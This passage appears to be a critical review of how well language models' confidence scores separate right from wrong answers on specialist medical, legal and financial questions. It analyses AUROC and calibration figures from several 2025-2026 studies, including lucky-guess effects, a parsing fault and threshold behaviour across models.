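The paper describes confidence with an AUROC of 0.78 as well calibrated, but AUROC measures ranking, and the paper reports no calibration metric. Its AUROC figures for the margin on MedXpertQA also differ: 0.506 in the main results, 0.45 in a comparison of three token-based scores, and 0.391 in a test on 200 questions. None of these suggests a useful ranking, but it is unclear whether wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence than right ones. In the 200-question test, verbalised confidence also had an AUROC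 of 0.391, and agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.522.

The researchers then tried to correct the margin. The abstract mentions five corrections, but the results table lists only four, with AUROCs of 0.494 to 0.507 on MedXpertQA. Two of the four could not have helped. One reverses the score, which changes an AUROC of 0.506 to 0.494, and the other applies a strictly increasing transformation to the ranks, which leaves it at 0.506. The remaining two use density ratios, which measure how much a question resembles those in MedQA, and that resemblance need not indicate which specialist questions the model gets right. One of these two cut the AUROC on MMLU-Pro from 0.891 to 0.160, so it must have largely reversed the order of the scores. These failures therefore add little to the original finding that the margin did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

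The paper recommends retrieving documents for every question unless someone has validated confidence on the target domain. On MedXpertQA, this advice would hold even if confidence were perfect, because 85% of answers were wrong without retrieval and almost every question needed documents. Retrieval corrected 66 wrong answers but made 13 right answers wrong. A perfect confidence score would have avoided those 13 losses and reached an accuracy of 28%, only two points more than retrieving every time.

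### How much lucky guesses explain

Some of the fall from 0.781 to 0.506 is an effect of multiple choice, as with GPQA's four-option questions. Suppose again that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, and that its confidence separates the two perfectly. With ten options and an accuracy of 14.8%, the model would know about 53 answers in 1,000 and guess another 95 correctly. The 53 known answers outrank every wrong answer, while the 95 lucky guesses only tie with them, so the AUROC is

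$$\frac{53}{148} \cdot 1 + \frac{95}{148} \cdot 0.5 = 0.68.$$

In general, for accuracy $a$ and $m$ options,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{2a(m-1)}.$$

With ten options and an accuracy of 80%, the formula gives 0.99. It is an illustration and does not describe how any real model answers. The table compares its results with the measured values. Some of these come from the same study's tests of larger models, which used verbalised confidence and 200 questions per benchmark.

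| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | AUROC in the illustration | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, MedQA | 72.2% | 0.94 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 0.68 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, MedQA | 94.5% | 0.99 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, MedXpertQA | 57.5% | 0.96 | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1, MedQA | 95.0% | 0.99 | 0.842 |
| GLM-5.1, MedXpertQA | 45.0% | 0.93 | 0.538 |

On MedQA, Qwen2.5-32B's margin achieved about 64% of the possible improvement over chance (0.28 out of 0.44). The same proportion on MedXpertQA would give an AUROC of 0.62. By this rough estimate, lucky guesses account for a little over half of the fall. The rest is probably real, because 0.62 lies above the 95% interval around 0.506, which runs from about 0.43 to 0.58.

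Guessing evenly among ten options explains very little of the falls for Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.1, because both models answered many more specialist questions correctly. The falls might be better explained if a model can usually rule out eight of the options and then guesses between the remaining two. In that case, the formula with $m = 2$ gives 0.63 at an accuracy of 57.5%, close to the 0.614 measured for Qwen3.7-Plus. The study does not show how often this happens, but researchers could check how the model's probability is spread over the options.

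The paper concludes that the pattern holds for all five larger models. The evidence is good for Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5, whose AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.532. Kimi-K2.6's AUROC was near chance on every benchmark and slightly higher on MedXpertQA (0.493) than on MedQA (0.461). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 0.542 to 0.408, but the model made only eight errors on MedQA, so the 0.542 is uncertain by about 0.20 either way.

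Difficulty also does not fully explain why the three models declined. Their accuracy on MMLU-Pro was between 88% and 93.5%, about the same as on MedQA, yet their AUROCs there were only 0.627 to 0.674.

### Professional questions on a broad exam

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) found that models' confidence scores performed better on professional questions than on other questions in the same exam, which suggests that specialist subject matter does not itself make the scores worse. He asked 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, sorted into six groups of 250, and had each model state a confidence from 0 to 100 with its answer. The professional group includes law, medicine and accounting.

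| Group | Mean AUROC | Models in which it ranked first | Models in which it ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Professional questions ranked first in all 500 bootstrap samples of the questions. After Holm's correction, their lead was significant over every group except factual recall, and no other difference between groups was significant.

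Professional questions also had the lowest mean accuracy, 82.8%, compared with 92.2% for the humanities. Neither subject nor difficulty therefore has a simple relationship with AUROC here. However, the six groups span a narrow range of difficulty, and all are far easier for these models than MedXpertQA was for Qwen2.5-32B, so the atlas results don't contradict the collapse on specialist questions.

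Cacioli suggests that answers to professional questions depend on specific facts, which a model has either learned or not, whereas on a formal problem a model can follow plausible steps to a wrong answer. He did not test this explanation. The prompt may also have contributed, because it did not ask for reasoning before the answer. That probably hurts more on calculations than on questions about legal rules.

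The result holds for the groups on average, but not for every subject in them. Subjects from the same group were no more alike in AUROC than subjects from different groups, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between professional subjects and scientific and formal ones (p = 0.18). Confidence scores that work well on professional questions overall may therefore not work well on tax law.

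The atlas's profiles of individual models are also unreliable. When Cacioli randomly split the questions into halves and compared each model's six AUROCs between them, the median correlation was only 0.16. Half of the 198 combinations of model and question group contain 20 errors or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile, for example, shows an AUROC of 0.889 on professional questions and 0.485 on natural science. The intervals for these two values do not overlap, but the run was incomplete and the gap is the widest among 33 models.

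The atlas also shows how a newer model can have a better AUROC without being better at assigning low confidence to its wrong answers. Cacioli looked at questions that the older model of a pair had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

| | Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC over all questions | 0.565 to 0.771 | 0.708 to 0.798 |
| Confident errors by the older model | 321 | 80 |
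| Share that the newer model answered correctly | 82.6% | 35.0% |
| Change in confidence on those still wrong | −2.7 points | −7.9 points |

Gemma improved mostly by no longer making its earlier errors. On the 32 questions that only the newer Gemma got wrong, its mean confidence was still 90.8. Opus 4.5 became less confident in the errors it continued to make. Gemma's kind of improvement may disappear on specialist text, where models make more errors, while Opus's has a better chance of lasting. The atlas does not test either model on harder questions.

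### A software fault that looked like poor confidence

The first version of the atlas reported an AUROC of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B and described its confidence as highly variable and almost unrelated to correctness. Cacioli later found that the software had failed to extract a confidence from 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had filled in 50 each time. On the 518 usable answers, the AUROC was 0.800.

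The size of the error follows from counting pairs. About 12% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer have two real scores, and in those the AUROC is 0.80. In 43% of the pairs, both answers have the default value and tie. The other 45% combine a real score with a default. Real scores are nearly always above 50, so the right answer wins about half of these pairs and the wrong answer wins the other half. The average is

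$$0.12 \cdot 0.80 + 0.88 \cdot 0.5 = 0.54,$$

close to the reported 0.530. A default in the middle of the scale therefore erased most of a good ranking, even though accuracy was nearly the same with and without a readable confidence.

The corrected figure does not come from a random sample of answers, because the share of missing numbers varied from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall. Cacioli advises against interpreting the model's results for separate groups at all. The interval for formal reasoning, one of these groups, runs from 0.13 to 0.92.

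### One specialty, two kinds of task

Two studies from October 2026 test decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each without writing any text. The best-known decision model is Jev, from TypeSafe. These models are useful for testing confidence because they produce probabilities directly, so no prompt or parser can fail as it did for GPT-oss-120B.

Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, kept the specialty the same and changed the task. The first task used 172 questions about joint and autoimmune diseases from Spain's exam for specialist training, asked in Spanish and in English. The second used diagnostic case descriptions, each with a list of 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. Most of the descriptions were published reports of rare diseases or conditions that resemble them. The list contained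 the correct diagnosis in 52 cases.

Jev's AUROC was 0.904 on the exam in Spanish, 0.916 on the exam in English and 0.737 on the cases. Its accuracy was 93.0%, 91.9% and 50.0%, respectively. Both measures were nearly the same in the two languages, even though Jev's main training language is English, but were much lower on the cases. The comparison is imprecise because Jev made only 12 errors on the Spanish exam and there were only 52 cases. By the symmetric formula, the fall in AUROC from the Spanish exam to the cases is 0.17, with an interval from about 0 to 0.33.

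Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on all 1,273 MedQA test questions in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. Together, the two studies show how a fixed confidence threshold of 0.90 performs.

| Test | Accuracy | Answers at or above 0.90 | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.3% | 68.9% | 1.7% |
| Rheumatology exam, Spanish | 93.0% | 75.6% | 1.5% |
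| Rheumatology exam, English | 91.9% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rheumatology cases | 50.0% | 25.0% | 15.4% |

The threshold worked equally well on general and specialist exam questions, but errors were about ten times as common among the accepted case diagnoses. (That 15.4% is two errors out of 13, so it is only a rough estimate.)

The larger share of wrong answers would by itself produce most of this increase. On the Spanish exam, 80% of Jev's right answers and 17% of its wrong answers reached the threshold. If the same percentages had applied to the 26 right and 26 wrong case diagnoses, about 17% of accepted answers would have been wrong. But Jev was less confident on the cases, and only 42% of right diagnoses and 8% of wrong ones reached the threshold, so it accepted far fewer of both.

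OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which Madrid-García and colleagues ran as a decision model, did better on the cases, with an accuracy of 63.5% and an AUROC of 0.876. GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model that writes its answers as text, had an accuracy of 76.9% and an AUROC of 0.872. All 23 diagnoses to which Sol gave a probability of at least 0.90 were right. Confidence scores on the harder task were therefore often poor, but not for every model. Two small general models running on local hardware had AUROCs of 0.570 and 0.620.

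The exam was too easy to be a useful test of GPT-6 Sol's confidence. Sol made one error in 172 questions, on the prevention of hip fractures, and that may be a fault in the answer key, which was more than ten years old. Several other models' answers to that question also differed from the key. If the key is out of date, Sol made no errors and its AUROC is undefined.

### When none of the options is right

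In clinical practice, unlike in exams, the correct diagnosis may not be among the options considered. It was missing from the list of candidates in another 18 cases, so every answer was wrong. A confidence threshold of 0.90 would still have accepted at least one of these answers for six of the nine model configurations.

Madrid-García and colleagues then added "None of the above" to every list. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 cases where it was correct, and Microsoft's decision model chose it in 3. GPT-6 Sol never did. The open-source model Laya chose it in 9 of those 18 cases, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a listed diagnosis was right. A model can express uncertainty by spreading its probability over several diagnoses, but it cannot directly indicate that the right one is missing unless the list includes such an option. An AUROC from an ordinary exam cannot measure how well a model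 detects a missing answer, because every question on the exam lists the right one.

### Different models on the same questions

The choice of model can affect AUROC as much as the choice of subject. Freyer and colleagues compared 13 decision models on the same MedQA questions and found AUROCs from 0.766 to 0.901. That difference of 0.135 is larger than the 0.095 difference between the best and worst subject groups in the atlas.

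Error rates among high-probability answers also differed between models. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, Jev's average probability was 0.982 and 98.3% of its answers were right. Solar Decide had 1,017 answers in this range, with an average probability of 0.979, but only 89.2% were right. The error rate for a related model, Solar Decide Flash, was 12.8%. Kev 4B was the least accurate model overall, at 67.7%, yet only 6 of its 199 answers in this range were wrong. Anyone who replaces the model therefore needs to set the confidence threshold again, even if the questions stay the same.

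Rerunning the same model can change which answers pass a confidence threshold. When Freyer and colleagues ran all the questions three times, four of the models returned the same probabilities every time, but Jev returned exactly the same probability for its chosen answer in all three runs on only 45% of questions. The average change between two runs was only about 0.014, but that could move an answer with a probability near 0.90 across the threshold.

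These are public exam questions, so some of the models may have memorised more of them than others.

### Differences between medical specialties

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compares 11 clinical fields using 1,810 questions. It measures confidence mainly by semantic entropy over ten sampled answers, treating answers that choose the same option as having the same meaning. The table shows some of the results for three OpenAI models.

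| Specialty | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini AUROC | GPT-4o-mini AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 93.9% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Paediatrics | 89.9% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Cardiology | 89.5% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 89.9% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93.2% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31.2% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

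GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate in cardiology and obstetrics, but its AUROCs differed by 0.15. Each field had 145 questions and about 15 errors, so the gap could be due to chance, and it is much smaller for the other two models. Clinical laboratory science ranks near the bottom by AUROC for GPT-4.1 and near the top for the others. As in the atlas, one model's profile is a poor guide to another's. AUROCs in clinical psychology and paediatrics were good for all three models, which is better evidence that the field matters, although GPT-4.1 made only six or seven errors in clinical psychology.

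In speech-language pathology, by contrast, all 13 models answered only 27% to 35% of the four-option questions correctly, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The larger models got more than 80% right in every other field from the same source, including occupational therapy. In the illustration above, lucky guesses alone would limit GPT-4.1's AUROC to about 0.63. A faulty answer key would also produce accuracy near 25% and an AUROC near 0.5, so it would be worth having a specialist check the key before concluding that models lack this knowledge.

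The calibration results for this field cannot be right either. Testoni and Calixto report an average of ECE and Brier score of 0.016 for GPT-4.1. If a score has no information about which answers are right, the best choice is a constant confidence of 0.31, which would give a Brier score of 0.215 and an average of 0.107. An average as low as 0.016 would require confidence close to 1 for nearly all right answers and close to 0 for nearly all wrong ones, which is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.50.

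The questions also fell into six types. Questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest, and those asking for definitions were the easiest. Confidence generally separated right from wrong answers less well on the harder types. However, Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model and one of the least accurate, had the best AUROC on every question type. When sampling was more random, it answered 42% of all questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.868.

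That is higher than the 0.77 that the guessing formula gives for four options at this accuracy, so the formula is not a true upper limit. It assumes that a model gets a quarter of its guesses right. Exam writers choose plausible wrong options, and a small model that tends to pick them will guess correctly less often. Its correct answers then include fewer lucky guesses alongside those based on real knowledge.

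### Does medical training improve confidence?

Two of the models that Testoni and Calixto tested had additional training on biomedical text. The table compares them with general models of the same size, again in the version with more random sampling.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 58.3% | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 |
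| Llama-3.1-70B, general | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B, biomedical | 69.9% | 0.856 | 0.093 |

The smaller biomedical model was more accurate and better calibrated than the general model of the same size, but the larger one was less accurate and worse calibrated than its general counterpart. Both biomedical models had slightly lower AUROC, though differences this small could be due to chance. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the medical text, because the biomedical models were trained from Llama 3 and the general models are from the later Llama 3.1 series.

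OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate model on questions about procedures, at 71.5%, but had the worst AUROC and calibration on them. A hospital that chose it for its accuracy on these questions would also get the least reliable confidence scores on them.

Testoni and Calixto also tested a simpler confidence measure on two models that write out their reasoning. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait" in the reasoning, then fitted a regression to labelled answers. On the six common specialties, this performed nearly as well as semantic entropy and took less computation, because it needs only one answer per question. On the five less common specialties, it still worked for DeepSeek-R1-70B but helped little for s1.1-32B. More uses of "Wait" predicted an error for DeepSeek-R1-70B but a right answer for s1.1-32B, so weights fitted for one model should not be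 used for another.

### Reasoning models on law, medicine and finance

The text of a model's reasoning was also useful in a much larger comparison that includes law. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) present RMCB, a collection of 347,496 answers from six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained confidence estimators on ten datasets and tested them on six others, so the test in each field involves a change of dataset.

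| Field | Training data | Test data | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | LEXam | LegalBench | 21,167 |
| Medicine | MedQA | MedMCQA | 6,150 |
| Finance | TAT-QA | FinQA | 1,138 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | MATH | 5,000 |
| General | six datasets | MMLU-Pro and BBH | 18,496 |

Each estimator was trained on all ten datasets combined, with 1,000 questions from each. The next table gives results for some of the estimators, averaged over the test datasets and then over the models.

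| Estimator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ETTIN, a small separate model that reads the question and the reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA, the same with the reasoning divided into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Graph network over the activations at each step | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Simpler network over the same activations | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Network over token probabilities at each step | 0.639 | 0.178 |
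| Verbalised confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |

ETTIN-HGA has the best ECE in the table, and its AUROC is only 0.002 below the best, so a user who had to pick one of these estimators could choose it and lose almost no AUROC. Verbalised confidence is poor on both metrics. These results give little support to Khanmohammadi and colleagues' conclusion that there is a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, which they base on different methods having the best AUROC and the best ECE.

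More importantly, even the best AUROC is low. Elaborate networks over the activations did barely better than simple ones, and the estimator that read only the text did slightly better than all of them. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator relied partly on passage length, and the text-only estimator could use similar shortcuts, but RMCB's overall results do not show how much the estimator's ranking depends on them.

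Legal questions make up 41% of the test set but only a sixth of the overall AUROC, which averages all datasets equally. The overall AUROC is therefore weak evidence about legal text. The legal portion also involves a substantial change of task, from university law exams to LegalBench, a collection of many legal-reasoning tasks. A low score on it could come from the change of task as easily as from the legal content.

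On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the reliability curves of nearly all the estimators were almost flat, which means that answers with high confidence were hardly more likely to be right than those with low confidence. Testoni and Calixto also took some of their questions from MedMCQA, but semantic entropy had an AUROC above 0.85 for most of the models they tested. The two studies used different models, and the rest of their questions differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that medical exam text is not the main obstacle. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test semantic entropy or any other method that compares repeated samples, because generating several long chains of reasoning for each question would have taken too much computation.

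Missing answers may also have affected the comparison between models. The researchers removed about 6.5% of the outputs, mainly because they were empty or stuck in a loop. One small model, Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, kept only 85% of its test answers, while QwQ-32B kept 98%. If models most often fail to produce a usable answer on questions they would have got wrong, the smaller model was scored on an easier set of questions, and its accuracy and AUROC are not strictly comparable with the larger model's.
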